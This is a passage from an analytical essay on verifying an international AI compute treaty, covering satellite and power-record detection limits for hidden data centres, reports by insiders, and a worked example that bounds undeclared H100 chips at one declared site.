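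Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A facility of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one test they cite, an automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, though four is a very small sample. The threshold also becomes less useful as chips improve. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for the new equipment in Omaha, a 10-megawatt building would have the computing power of about 45,000 H100s.

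Electricity records have similar limits. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses also have loads of around 0.1 megawatts. An operator could generate its own power, but this can leave traces too. Epoch AI uses gas turbine permits in its searches, and 404 Media reports that xAI installed turbines across the state border in Mississippi to supply its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis.

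Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as a treaty lowers its threshold, searching for hidden chips will become intractable before monitoring declared chips or tracking new ones does. Monitoring and tracking both start from chips the verifier knows about, and neither gets fundamentally harder at a lower threshold. A search for hidden chips has to find buildings nobody has identified, and at lower thresholds those buildings give off weaker signals and there are more ordinary buildings to confuse them with. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out with full confidence if its operator actively conceals it.

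*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, by MIRI, a research institute that has proposed its own international agreement, concludes that a combination of methods makes it highly unlikely that an evader could keep such an operation secret. Baker and colleagues rely heavily on people reporting secret sites. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, and builders, suppliers and maintenance staff, who may not be on that list, could also report a site. Splitting a cluster between many small sites makes each building harder to see, but probably requires more accomplices. Baker and colleagues also concede that a small, loyal and closely watched team could keep a secret, and that automation may reduce the number of people who need to know.

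Koopmanschap and Barten partly answer their own pessimism. Their 10,000-chip limit comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. If a treaty successfully tracked every new chip, the search would also have to be done only once, for chips made before tracking began. This last point seems the most persuasive, but it makes the initial census decisive, because a million chips missed at the start could remain hidden for as long as they worked.

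### A bound for one declared site

These kinds of evidence are more useful together. Suppose an operator declares 16,000 H100s in one building, and the verifier finds the following:

- *Ports.* Signed statements cover all 288,000 NVLink connections and every network port. They match, so any hidden chip must use a slow path or sit behind a false statement.
- *Power.* Meters on the supply lines show that the computing equipment used an average of 17 megawatts over a month. From the declared work and tests on its own H100s, the verifier calculates that the disclosed chips must have used at least 15.2. The other 1.8 megawatts could power 1,800 H100s, or about 8,000 H100-equivalents of the newest chips.
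- *Output.* The declared work implies a utilisation of 50%, and the verifier allows up to 55%. Another 1,600 chips could have helped with it.
- *Sales.* The manufacturer sold the operator 17,000 H100s. A repair company confirms that it has 600 of the 1,000 that didn't attest, so 400 are missing.

The smallest number, 400, is an upper bound only if the operator bought every chip through recorded sales. The figure of 1,600 leaves out chips that did secret work. The limit of 8,000 H100-equivalents applies wherever the chips came from, but only if the meters cover every source of power.

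Suppose the verifier is 90% sure that the sales records are complete and 90% sure that the meters cover everything. It can then be 90% sure of the limit of 400. The limit of 8,000 fails only if both assumptions are false, which would have a 1% chance if they were independent. But an operator willing to buy smuggled chips is also more likely to install a hidden generator. If such an operator did so half the time, the chance would be 5%, and the verifier could be 95% confident that the site has no more than the equivalent of 24,000 H100s.

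This is ample for the Commerce Department's proposed threshold of 10^20 operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s, but far from adequate for the superintelligence draft. At full theoretical speed, the 8,000 undisclosed H100-equivalents could reach that draft's limit of 10^24 operations in 35 hours, and the 400 missing H100s could reach it in 29 days.

Undeclared work on the disclosed chips would add to whatever the hidden ones did. Baker and colleagues suggest handling such combinations with a buffer, for example by testing for each type of violation at half the threshold that applies to the total. The bound also covers only one site. Another building just below 10 megawatts, which a satellite might miss, could house 10,000 more H100s.
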